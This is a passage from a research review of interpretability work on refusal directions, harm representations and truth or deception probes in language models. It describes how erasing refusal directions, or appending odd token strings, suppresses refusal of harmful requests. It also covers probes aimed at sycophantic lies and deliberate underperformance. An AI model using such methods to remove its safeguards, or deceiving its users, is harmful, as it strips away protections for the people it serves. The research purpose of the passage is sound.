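Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik requests did not reliably affect refusal in any of the languages, including their own. This is limited evidence for separate refusal directions, because if a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, comparing harmful and harmless Bashkir requests may reveal little about refusal. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer Ivanova used, with a cosine of about −0.01, but they were more alike at later layers. Ivanova also warns that the translations were hardest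 to check in Bashkir.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) argues more strongly against a universal direction. The researchers studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected the translated requests and wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language, the researchers took the difference in activations between harmful and safe requests and compared it with the English refusal direction. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, all the cosine similarities were between −0.15 and 0.15, except for Swahili in Llama, at about 0.46.

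These results count against the claim that every language has a parallel direction. They are weaker evidence about whether the English direction would work in these languages, because Oppong and colleagues analysed activations, not the models' replies. In Ivanova's experiment, the English direction more than halved compliance in Bashkir, even though the Bashkir direction was unrelated to it at that layer. A low cosine between the English direction and another language's direction therefore doesn't rule out transfer from English.

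### Other request formats and reasoning models

There is less evidence on whether the direction works the same way when a request takes a different form. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in both open-ended and multiple-choice form. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal direction was more strongly present for the open-ended questions that the model refused than for the multiple-choice ones. Both formats covered the same subjects, which suggests that the direction does not simply track dangerous topics. In Qwen3 8B, the difference was close to zero and the model refused few questions, so the paper treats that result as only suggestive.

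Reasoning models are a harder case because they write a chain of thought before the final reply. An ordinary chat model has to determine whether to refuse by the time it begins its reply, and Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction at that point. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of thought and five replies from each chain. Replies that followed the same chain were more consistent about refusing than replies that followed different chains, so the outcome was not always settled before the reasoning began.

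They also computed refusal directions by comparing requests a model consistently refused with ones it consistently answered. Removing these directions still reduced refusal, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and did more damage to the models' general abilities. The evidence that a single direction mediates refusal is therefore strongest for chat models that reply immediately, and only partial for reasoning models.

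### Harm, refusal and other reasons to decline

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when they lack the ability to do a task or the user hasn't supplied enough information. Arditi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used only harmful requests as examples of what a model should refuse, so their results do not show that the same direction mediates these other refusals. A later study, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), found that adding directions taken from such refusals also makes a model refuse more.

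It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Their method could not distinguish these possibilities, because they removed harmful requests the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse.

Some of their other results suggest that the direction represents harm. They looked for it in the base versions of four models and found that it was strongly present for harmful requests and weak for harmless ones, much as in the chat versions. Base models have had no training to refuse, so the direction can hardly represent a decision to refuse in them. Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training connects an existing representation to refusal. The replies from Gemma 7B are also consistent with the direction representing harm, because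 they described harmless requests as dangerous or unethical. However, a model trained to give such reasons whenever it refuses might give them even if the direction represented refusal.

A test on Qwen 1.8B suggests the opposite. Adding certain strings of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request makes a chat model answer it. With one such string, the direction was only about as strong as for harmless requests, although the request was still harmful. Random strings of the same length did not have this effect. Arditi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that found similar strings changed a representation of harmfulness very little. If both findings hold, the direction represents something closer to the decision to refuse than to the recognition of harm. But the Qwen test used only one string in one small model.

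Zhao and colleagues found that adding a separate harmfulness direction does not always cause refusal, and that the refusal direction generally has a stronger effect. What refusal depends on may also differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that refusal depended on harm in two of the four models it compared and on broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear.

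## The case that refusal has several parts

Some researchers accept that one direction can control whether a model refuses, but argue that there is more to refusal than this. They make three separate claims:

- Models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal.
- Many directions can control refusal.
- Refusals for different reasons correspond to different directions.

Some of this is compatible with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who claimed only that one direction was enough to control the refusal of harmful requests in each model they tested.

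### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B refused fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the template markers that normally follow the request. This suggested that a model may detect harm by the end of the request but form its refusal at the markers.

To test this, they used harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" to make money. For the activation x of each request, they computed:

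score = cos(x, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(x, average for answered harmless requests)

If activations depend mainly on harm, harmful requests that the model answered should have positive scores and harmless requests that it refused should have negative ones. If they depend mainly on refusal, the signs should be reversed. In all three models, the average scores matched the harm pattern at the last token of the request and the refusal pattern at the last marker, although in Llama 2 the refusal pattern appeared only in later layers.

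The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker. Adding either one made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests. At the layer where each worked best, the refusal rate was 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect.

In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But this is limited evidence that they have different functions, because the researchers took them from different tokens. Since both directions can cause refusals, showing that they differ requires a task in which they should have opposite effects. The researchers designed one, which they call reply inversion:

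1. They take a harmless request, such as the question about killing the lights, and append a question asking whether it could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
2. Without any intervention, the model replies "No".
3. They add the harmfulness direction. If this makes the model treat the request as harmful, the reply should change to "Certainly".
4. They run the prompt again with the refusal direction instead. If this only makes the model more inclined to decline, the reply should still be "No".

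The results below combine this task with the earlier experiment on ordinary requests.

| Direction added | Harmless request alone | Harmless request with the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses more often | Changes towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses more often | Mostly stays at "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals and also produces the reply "Certainly". Both effects make sense if the direction makes a request seem more harmful. A direction that simply meant "yes" or "no" would explain only one of them. For harmful requests, where the correct reply is "Certainly", subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

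However, the researchers added the two directions at different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the appended question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every token in the prompt, including the markers. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from where they added each direction. They also had to word the question differently for different models, because these small models sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

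Further training gives some evidence that harm and refusal can change separately. When the researchers trained the models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to accept new harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores at the end of the request hardly changed. The refusal representation also remained. A direction computed from the requests that the models now accepted still caused refusals when added, though slightly less effectively.

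### Different kinds of harm

Models may not represent harmfulness along a single direction. Zhao and colleagues sorted harmful requests into risk categories and computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for the other categories. The corresponding average for the refusal directions was 0.89.

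They then used reply inversion to test whether these differences mattered. For harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, they subtracted a harmfulness direction and recorded how often the model replied "No", which meant it no longer treated the request as harmful.

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | Replies of "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
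| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

These are the best results over all layers, so they may be somewhat optimistic, but the contrast between categories is large. A model may distinguish several kinds of harm that all lead to much the same refusal signal, and this fits the claim that a single direction controls refusal.

Harm directions vary, which also limits their use for detection. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to the average for harmful requests or for harmless ones. They tested it on texts that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation, using activations from Qwen2 and Llama 3. It recognised only 20% to 53% of the harmful texts, depending on the category, but 83% to 96% after they added a small number of examples, such as 50, from the category being tested. The representation of harm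 in these models therefore contains useful information about unfamiliar categories, but a direction averaged over a few familiar ones may miss it.

### How far the separation holds in other models

The three models Zhao and colleagues studied had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, published in September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson compared four newer models, including GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In that model, the harmfulness direction at the end of the request had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction found later in the text. This looks like the same separation Zhao and colleagues found.

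But the result depends heavily on where the refusal direction comes from. When Reblitz-Richardson took it from the end of the request, its cosine with the harmfulness direction was 0.977. The two directions came from largely overlapping comparisons between requests, so this value is not very informative. Within the model's written reasoning, where overlap is less of a problem, the cosine was 0.49. Harm and refusal are distinguishable in GPT-OSS, but they are less separate than a single low cosine would suggest.

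Reblitz-Richardson also tried reply inversion on other models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% of replies in the first test but none in a repeat that used vectors of matched length and random directions as a control. Zhao and colleagues had reported the expected effect in Llama 3 8B, so the evidence on the Llama family is mixed.

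The study's main experiment tested what information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson first found directions that separate morally significant text from neutral text, then took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and patched only the part of the activation along those directions. This measured how much of the full patch's effect the directions accounted for.

In OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, patching one moral direction accounted for 5% of the effect on moral judgement, and patching 16 accounted for 66%. For refusal, the share reached 27% with three moral directions and did not rise with more. A single harmfulness direction accounted for a similar share, 33%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on recognising harm and makes little use of broader moral information.

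This conclusion is tentative because there were only 42 pairs of requests, and Reblitz-Richardson's confidence interval for the difference between refusal and judgement includes zero. OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a graded test.

In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement. Erasing the refusal direction also reduced the accuracy of the model's moral judgements from 75% to about 60%, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. Refusal and moral judgement therefore seem to share much of the same information in this model. The result for Qwen2.5 7B fell between those for OLMo and Llama, but the 19 pairs of requests were too few for a firm conclusion.

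Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the separation varies by layer. *HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers might therefore mistake them for a single direction.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's components. A probe identified the language of the text with 99.6% accuracy at the first layer but only 40% at layer 11, so the middle layers had discarded much of the information about language. The model detected harm in these middle layers. The change in activations that accompanied refusal became much larger in later layers and was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction throughout (cosine at most 0.10).

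If models represent harm and refusal separately, this could help explain why they often refuse less reliably outside English. A model might recognise harm about equally well in two languages, but that recognition might lead to refusal less often in one of them.

These findings are compatible with one direction controlling refusal, but they make it less likely that this direction represents harm. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the markers after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations depend mainly on whether the model refuses.

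### Many directions that control refusal

The second claim concerns how many directions can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for other directions in chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They searched for directions by their effects on the model's replies, not by averaging activations. A refusal direction had to meet two conditions:

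- Adding more of it makes refusal steadily more likely.
- Erasing it makes the model answer harmful requests that it had refused, while leaving its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged.

The researchers found whole cones of directions that met these conditions, like those that Yu and colleagues found for truth. If b₁, …, b_N are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, their cone contains every vector of the form

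r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where each λᵢ is zero or positive and at least one is positive

With two basis vectors, b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither entry is negative. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (1, −1), which subtracts b₂. The coefficients can't be negative because, if adding b₂ makes the model more likely to refuse, subtracting it should make it less likely to refuse and might cancel the effect of b₁.

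A cone with two or more dimensions contains infinitely many directions, including pairs at right angles. Two directions can therefore both control refusal even if their cosine is 0, so a low cosine does not show that only one of them matters.

Two directions at right angles do not necessarily work independently. Suppose an activation has two entries, each with its own direction at right angles to the other, and the next layer adds the first entry to the second. An activation of (3, 0) then becomes (3, 3). If a researcher erases the first direction before this layer, the activation becomes (0, 0) and the layer leaves it unchanged, so the second direction loses its signal too.

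Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one does not change how strongly the other is present in the activations anywhere in the model, including after non-linear steps in later layers. In the invented example, the second entry would still have to reach 3 after the first was erased. The researchers found several directions that met this condition and affected refusal, and concluded that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms.

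It is less clear what these mechanisms are. Erasing any one direction in a cone must stop refusals. If each direction were a separate route to refusal and sufficient by itself, the others would still cause the refusal after one was erased. So the directions look more like contributions to one process, which fails if any of them is missing. This is compatible with representational independence, because two directions can leave each other unchanged and still affect the same later computation. A direction found by searching for an effect may also have little role in ordinary refusals, especially if the evidence for it comes mainly from adding it.

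The same study gives a reason to doubt that the difference in means isolates refusal. Erasing that direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while erasing a direction found by the search lowered it only to 56.7. Erasing the search's direction also lowered scores less in the six other models tested. The difference in means therefore probably includes something that affects how models answer these questions but is not necessary for refusal.

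This work contradicts the claim that a model has only one refusal direction. It does not contradict Arditi and colleagues' experiments.

### Refusals for different reasons

The third claim is that the direction depends on why the model declines. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, first published in February 2026, Joad and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, all of them chat models. They assembled 11 sets of requests from four existing collections:

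- Harm or policy (six sets), including hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give.
- Missing ability (two sets), such as requests to transcribe a recording or questions that treat the model as a person with a body.
- Missing information (two sets), made up of incomplete requests and questions with no determinate answer.
- Mistaken refusal (one set), made up of harmless requests that models may wrongly refuse because they look dangerous.

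For each set, the researchers took the difference in mean activations between 32 requests from that set and 32 ordinary harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but the full range was much wider.

| Pair of sets | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Unsupported tasks and questions with no determinate answer | 0.80 |
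| Help with crimes and mistaken refusals | 0.72 |
| Hate speech and unsupported tasks | 0.50 |
| General harm and incomplete requests | 0.13 |
| Mistaken refusals and incomplete requests | −0.06 |

Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the low cosines between categories. The directions also formed two clusters, one for harm, policy and mistaken refusals, and the other for refusals due to missing ability or information.

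Intermediate cosines are harder to interpret. Ten of the 11 directions used harmless requests from the same pool, which alone can make unrelated directions look similar. Suppose the averages for two categories are a and b, the average for harmless requests is c, and all three vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The directions a − c and b − c then have a cosine of 0.5, even though a and b are unrelated. A cosine of about 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal component.

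The directions might also differ because the requests have different topics. Joad and colleagues found that each set covered many topics and that most topics appeared in several sets. They also rewrote requests to change the reason for declining while keeping the topic, and computed new directions from the rewritten requests. When they rewrote harmful requests as ones beyond the model's abilities and added the new direction, 26 of 50 refusals cited the model's abilities or nature, compared with 6 before. The other five rewrites had little or no effect. Topic is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences between directions, but the evidence that the directions correspond to reasons for refusing is uneven.

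### Adding and erasing these directions

Joad and colleagues next added each direction while the models processed 100 requests they should refuse and 100 they should answer. They chose the requests so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At the main strength used for Gemma, every one of the 11 directions raised refusal to 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of those it should answer.

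The different refusal directions gave nearly identical results only at high strength, as Joad and colleagues acknowledge. They compare this similarity to a single control knob, but any direction that makes a model refuse everything will produce the same refusal rates. At moderate strength, the directions differed. In one test of Gemma, the direction from incomplete requests made it refuse 92% of the requests it should refuse and 38% of those it should answer. At the same strength, the direction from requests for professional advice gave 98% and 82%. Qwen was also an exception, because adding the direction from incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%.

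The directions also changed how the models refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model replied that it didn't understand the question if the direction from incomplete requests was added, and that it was a text-based AI without a body if the direction from unsupported tasks was added. In Gemma, adding either of the two missing-ability directions produced refusals that all cited the model's abilities or nature. The effect was less consistent in Llama, where the direction from questions that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals based on safety.

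Joad and colleagues also erased a direction derived from harmful requests and tested each category separately. The table shows how often the models still refused.

| Reason for refusing | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request treats the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Unsupported task | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Incomplete request | 34% | 11% | 15% |
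| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

After the safety direction was erased, refusal rates were mostly between roughly 30% and 50% for requests unrelated to safety, and almost zero for hate speech. This supports the view that the safety direction does not fully control the other kinds of refusal, but it also shows considerable overlap. Gemma had refused all of these requests before the intervention, so erasing the direction removed more than half of its refusals even in the categories unrelated to safety. The researchers selected the test requests by Gemma's behaviour and did not measure how often Llama and Qwen refused them beforehand, so the same comparison is not possible for those two models.

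In another test on Gemma, erasing the direction from any one of the 11 sets stopped at most about 14% of refusals, and for ten of the sets it stopped less than 5%. Yet adding any of the 11 directions could cause refusals, so a direction can be sufficient to make a model refuse without being necessary for refusal. Erasing a direction computed from a mixture of the sets worked much more broadly, though the result varied with the sample of requests. This suggests that the categories share something that a direction from a single category may not isolate.

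Joad and colleagues' results therefore contradict the broad claim that one direction fully controls every refusal. They only refine the narrower claim about harmful requests, by showing that it does not fully extend to refusals made for other reasons.

### Shared and category-specific features

To look for what the categories have in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of vectors from a large learned dictionary:

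x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

Training makes the sum close to the original activation while keeping most of the weights z at zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and hope it corresponds to something recognisable, such as a request for illegal activity. Unlike a single difference in means, this decomposition can show whether two directions with a modest cosine similarity contain some of the same features in different amounts.

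The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features at each layer. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often they were active for requests the model rightly refused than for harmless ones it answered. They then averaged the vectors of the ten highest-ranked features and added the result to the model's activations. In Gemma, this raised refusal much as the original directions had, while randomly chosen features had a much weaker effect. The results were more mixed in Llama, where features from the crime category made the model refuse 98% of the requests it should answer but only 59% of those it should refuse.

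To measure overlap, the researchers compared the 1,000 highest-ranked features for each category. At layer 20 of Gemma, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features. The paper also reports that 893 features appeared in all 11 lists, but this can't be right, because two of the lists share only 767. The pairwise figures still suggest substantial overlap. However, each list extends far beyond the ten features used to change the model's behaviour, and many of the lower-ranked ones may have little to do with refusal.

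Other features were specific to one category or a few. The researchers had GPT-4 label the highest-ranked features based on the texts that activated them most. It gave some of the shared features labels such as prohibited content or disinformation, and gave more specific features labels about harassment or audio transcription. These labels are only a rough guide, since one feature got a label about harmful public messages when the researchers used the combined data, but a label about unsupported media when they used requests beyond the model's abilities.

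Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal directions combine a shared core of features with features specific to each category of refusal. This would explain why adding directions with low cosine similarity to each other can have similar effects on whether a model refuses but different effects on the reason it gives. The evidence for a shared core would be stronger if erasing only the shared features stopped refusals in every category, while erasing the category-specific features changed only how the model refused.

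## The view that general and specific directions coexist

The evidence for a general truth direction and the evidence for task-dependent ones may both be sound. In February 2026, Ying and colleagues proposed the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which is that a model's activation space contains truth directions of every degree of generality. Under this hypothesis, some directions separate true from false in all domains, some in several related domains, and some in only one.

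They argue that a failed transfer test does not rule out a general direction. Training a probe returns one direction, although many others may classify the training data almost as well. If the probe fails on another domain, the direction it found is not general, but a general one may still exist. Training may have missed it because it classified the training data no better than the others. In Bürger and colleagues' experiments, for example, probes trained on affirmative statements missed a direction that also worked on negated ones. Similarly, a probe that transfers well does not rule out other directions that work in only one domain.

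### Five kinds of truth and one kind of lie

Ying and colleagues worked mainly with the chat model Llama 3.3 70B and built datasets for five kinds of truth. The table gives examples of four of them.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
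| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of these kinds, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous ones. The false versions variously use negations, changed quantities and substituted facts, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "not". The fifth kind, ethical truth, uses 4,000 short descriptions of conduct from an existing collection, each followed by the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong".

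The sycophantic lies came from multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, where Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to match the user's in only 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each lie with an honest reply to the same question and user biography, but with the user preferring the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both replies, so agreement alone does not distinguish them. The researchers also used three existing tests in which a model has a reason to deceive (insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play) and a set of lies told against the user's expectation.

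They averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply at layer 33 and trained logistic regression probes. On new examples from its own domain, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's domains. A probe trained on definitions, for example, scored 0.99 on empirical facts. These probes transferred to some of the deception tests, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Transfer in the other direction was also weak, with the sycophancy probe scoring 0.60 on definitions. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

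The study probably overstates slightly how well probes transfer among the five kinds of truth, because the researchers chose the layer, type of probe and tokens based on transfer among those same datasets. The statements are also easy. Poulis and colleagues point out that the study varied the kind of truth but kept difficulty similar, whereas their own probes failed when they kept to a single subject and made the statements harder to check. The study therefore doesn't show whether a probe for simple definitions would work on difficult logic.

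The failure on sycophantic lies may also have more than one cause. Replies in the five truth datasets usually state the claim itself, while those in the sycophancy dataset are sentences such as "I believe the best answer is (D)", in which only the letter matters. Averaging over all the tokens could dilute the information at that letter. The questions are also harder than the simple statements. A useful control would test the same probes on ordinary wrong answers in this format, with no user opinion in the prompt. If the probes failed there too, the multiple-choice format or the difficulty would be a better explanation than sycophancy.

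### Training on every domain at once

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, including sycophantic lies. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the single-domain probes had not found it.

However, Azizian and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a jointly trained probe may just be combining unrelated directions. Suppose truth moves activations by ±(2, 0, 0) in one domain, ±(0, 2, 0) in a second and ±(0, 0, 2) in a third, with little noise. A probe trained on all three can use the direction (1, 1, 1), which separates true from false in every domain even though the domains share no truth signal. A probe trained on only the first two will find (1, 1, 0), which is useless in the third.

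A joint probe is therefore expected to succeed on its training domains whether or not the model has a shared truth signal. Testing it on a domain left out of training would be much more informative, but Ying and colleagues do not report such a test for their joint probe. The nearest result is from a separate analysis, where probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethics scored 0.62 on sycophantic lies in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. These scores give little support to a direction that also covers sycophancy.

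Two earlier studies tested probes on tasks left out of training. Azizian and colleagues' probes did poorly on the omitted task, but were trained on only six datasets. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets from three other kinds: answering questions from memory, summarising, and completing sentences. The table gives average accuracy on those eight datasets for the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, where guessing would give 50%.

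| Training data | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of task only | 70.5% | 69.2% |
| Also other datasets of the tested kind | 69.5% | 71.4% |
| Also training examples from the test datasets | 71.6% | 79.1% |

Difference in means and logistic regression were both more accurate on the test datasets than asking the model whether each answer was correct, which was 64.8% accurate. Adding examples from those datasets to the training data hardly improved the difference in means, but it improved logistic regression by about ten points. A mixture of general and specific information would produce this pattern, with the general part giving an accuracy of about 70% and the specific part adding the rest. The extra ten points could also come from quirks of the datasets unrelated to truth.

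The variety of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Liu and colleagues' probes were nearly as accurate with ten examples from each dataset as with 800, and accuracy generally rose as the researchers added more kinds of task. Difference-in-means probes on the base version of Mistral 7B reached 77.1% accuracy. These probes used the concatenated outputs of several attention heads, often from different layers. Probes on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate. The study is good evidence that some information about correctness carries over to new tasks, but it does not show that one direction at one layer contains all of that information.

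### Do nearly orthogonal probes track different concepts?

Researchers who favour task-dependent truth also rely on the angles between probes. Probes for two tasks may not track different things just because they are nearly at right angles, but researchers still commonly infer that they do. For instance, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a probe that separates falsehoods people of a past era believed from other falsehoods, and treats its signal as distinct from truth because the probe is nearly orthogonal to a truth probe.

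An invented example shows why the inference can fail. Suppose that in both task A and task B, activations shift by (2, 0) for true statements and by (−2, 0) for false ones. A nuisance feature, unrelated to truth, also shifts them by ±(1, 1) in task A and by ±(1, −1) in task B, with each sign equally common among true and false statements. Each coordinate also has random noise with a variance of 0.1.

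In task A, the nuisance feature pushes both entries the same way. Subtracting the second entry from the first nearly cancels it, and linear discriminant analysis gives a probe proportional to (1.1, −1). In task B the nuisance feature pushes the entries in opposite directions, so the probe has to add them and is proportional to (1.1, 1). The cosine between the two probes is

(1.1 × 1.1 − 1 × 1) / (1.1² + 1²) = 0.21 / 2.21 ≈ 0.095

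The angle between them is about 85 degrees, although truth has exactly the same effect in both tasks.

Probe A's score is 1.1 times the first entry minus the second. In task B, truth contributes ±2.2 to this score and the nuisance feature contributes ±2.1, so before noise, true statements score 4.3 or 0.1 and false ones score −0.1 or −4.3. There are four equally common pairings of a true score with a false one. In three of them, the scores are so far apart that noise almost never reverses their order. In the fourth, 0.1 against −0.1, the true statement scores higher only about 62% of the time. Probe A's AUROC on task B is therefore (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.62) / 4, or about 0.90.

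| Direction | AUROC on task A | AUROC on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A, (1.1, −1) | about 1.00 | about 0.90 |
| Probe B, (1.1, 1) | about 0.90 | about 1.00 |
| Shared direction, (1, 0) | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

The shared direction separates true from false almost perfectly in both tasks. Probes trained on a single task miss it because each tilts away from it to cancel that task's nuisance feature. A probe trained on both tasks together finds it, since the two nuisance patterns balance out. Ying and colleagues believe this explains much of the failed transfer in earlier work.

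Adding the two single-task probes also gives a multiple of (1, 0), because their second entries cancel. So although Azizian and colleagues found that adding probes works about as well as joint training, this does not show that the tasks have separate directions.

The cosine also depends on the method used to find the directions. The difference in means points along (1, 0) in both tasks, so that method would give a cosine of 1 from the same data. Reporting the cosine from both methods would be informative. If even the differences in means have a low cosine, tilting to cancel a nuisance feature can't explain it, although the averages may still contain other features that are correlated with truth.

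A cosine that looks low can also be far above chance. Two random vectors in *n* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in size, or about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. The cut-off of 0.5 that Azizian and colleagues use is about 32 times that. But two probes with a cosine that far above chance don't necessarily share a truth signal, because both could be detecting something else, such as how difficult the question is.

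The example shows only that two directions can have a small cosine and still reflect a shared concept. Where the probe also fails to transfer, as it did on sycophantic lies, that failure is stronger evidence of a difference than the small cosine is.

### A cosine that takes the data into account

Mahalanobis cosine similarity gives more weight to the directions in which the data vary. This matters in the data of Ying and colleagues, where nearly all the variation occupies fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. For probes *a* and *b*, the formula is

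cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which includes the variation caused by truth. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If both probes tend to give high scores to the same statements, the value is close to 1, whatever the angle between the probes.

For task B in the example, the first entry has a variance of 5.1, the second has a variance of 1.1, and their covariance is −1. The Mahalanobis cosine of the two probes is therefore

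5.07 / √(9.47 × 5.07) ≈ 0.73

This reflects the good transfer far better than the plain cosine of 0.095.

Across pairs of real datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying and colleagues also ran simulations with five kinds of artificial data in 500 to 1,000 dimensions. R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine in these simulations and ranged from 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine.

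These figures are strong evidence that plain cosine is a poor measure of whether two probes do the same job, but weaker evidence about what the model represents. Computing the Mahalanobis cosine requires a probe already trained on the target task's labels. If that probe is nearly perfect, its scores are close to the labels, so correlating another probe's scores with them is almost the same as measuring transfer directly. The measure therefore can't predict transfer to an unlabelled task, and it doesn't explain why two probes agree. The pairs that failed, sycophancy probes and truth probes, are dissimilar by this measure as well.

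### Removing truth directions in stages

Joint training can show only that general directions exist. To show that specific ones exist alongside them, Ying and colleagues removed directions and checked what was left. Their first method builds on iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced to remove protected attributes such as gender from a model's representations. It fits a linear probe, erases the probe's direction and fits another probe to what remains, so each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.

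Ying and colleagues apply this in two stages. In the first, they train on all domains together and remove five directions in turn. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% (logical statements) to 100% (insider trading), and the later ones also worked broadly. They then remove directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as definitions, empirical facts and fiction. The paper gives the total removed as 14 in the main text but 21 in an appendix. In the second stage, they repeat the procedure on one domain at a time. Most of these directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in all the others.

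The number of directions found in the first stage is a poor guide to how many truth signals the model has. In task A of the invented example, erasing probe A's direction leaves only the perpendicular direction (1, 1.1). A second probe along that direction still has an AUROC of about 0.85, although there is only one truth signal. Probe A's direction was tilted, so erasing it removed only part of that signal. *Null It Out* notes that several directions can each partly capture one relation. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that a single projection along the difference in means removed gender from word vectors about as thoroughly as 35 rounds of the iterative method.

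The directions from the second stage are better evidence, because this kind of tilt does not easily explain them. In the example, training on both tasks together gives (1, 0), and erasing that direction leaves no truth signal for the second stage to find in either task. In the real data, some signal remained in each domain. But an accidental feature of a dataset would also produce a direction that works only on that dataset. Gemini may, for instance, have written its false definitions in a slightly different style from its true ones, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data could contain such features. Testing each specific direction on a second, independently written dataset from the same domain would help to show whether it tracks truth or an accidental feature.

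### Erasing one kind of truth with LEACE

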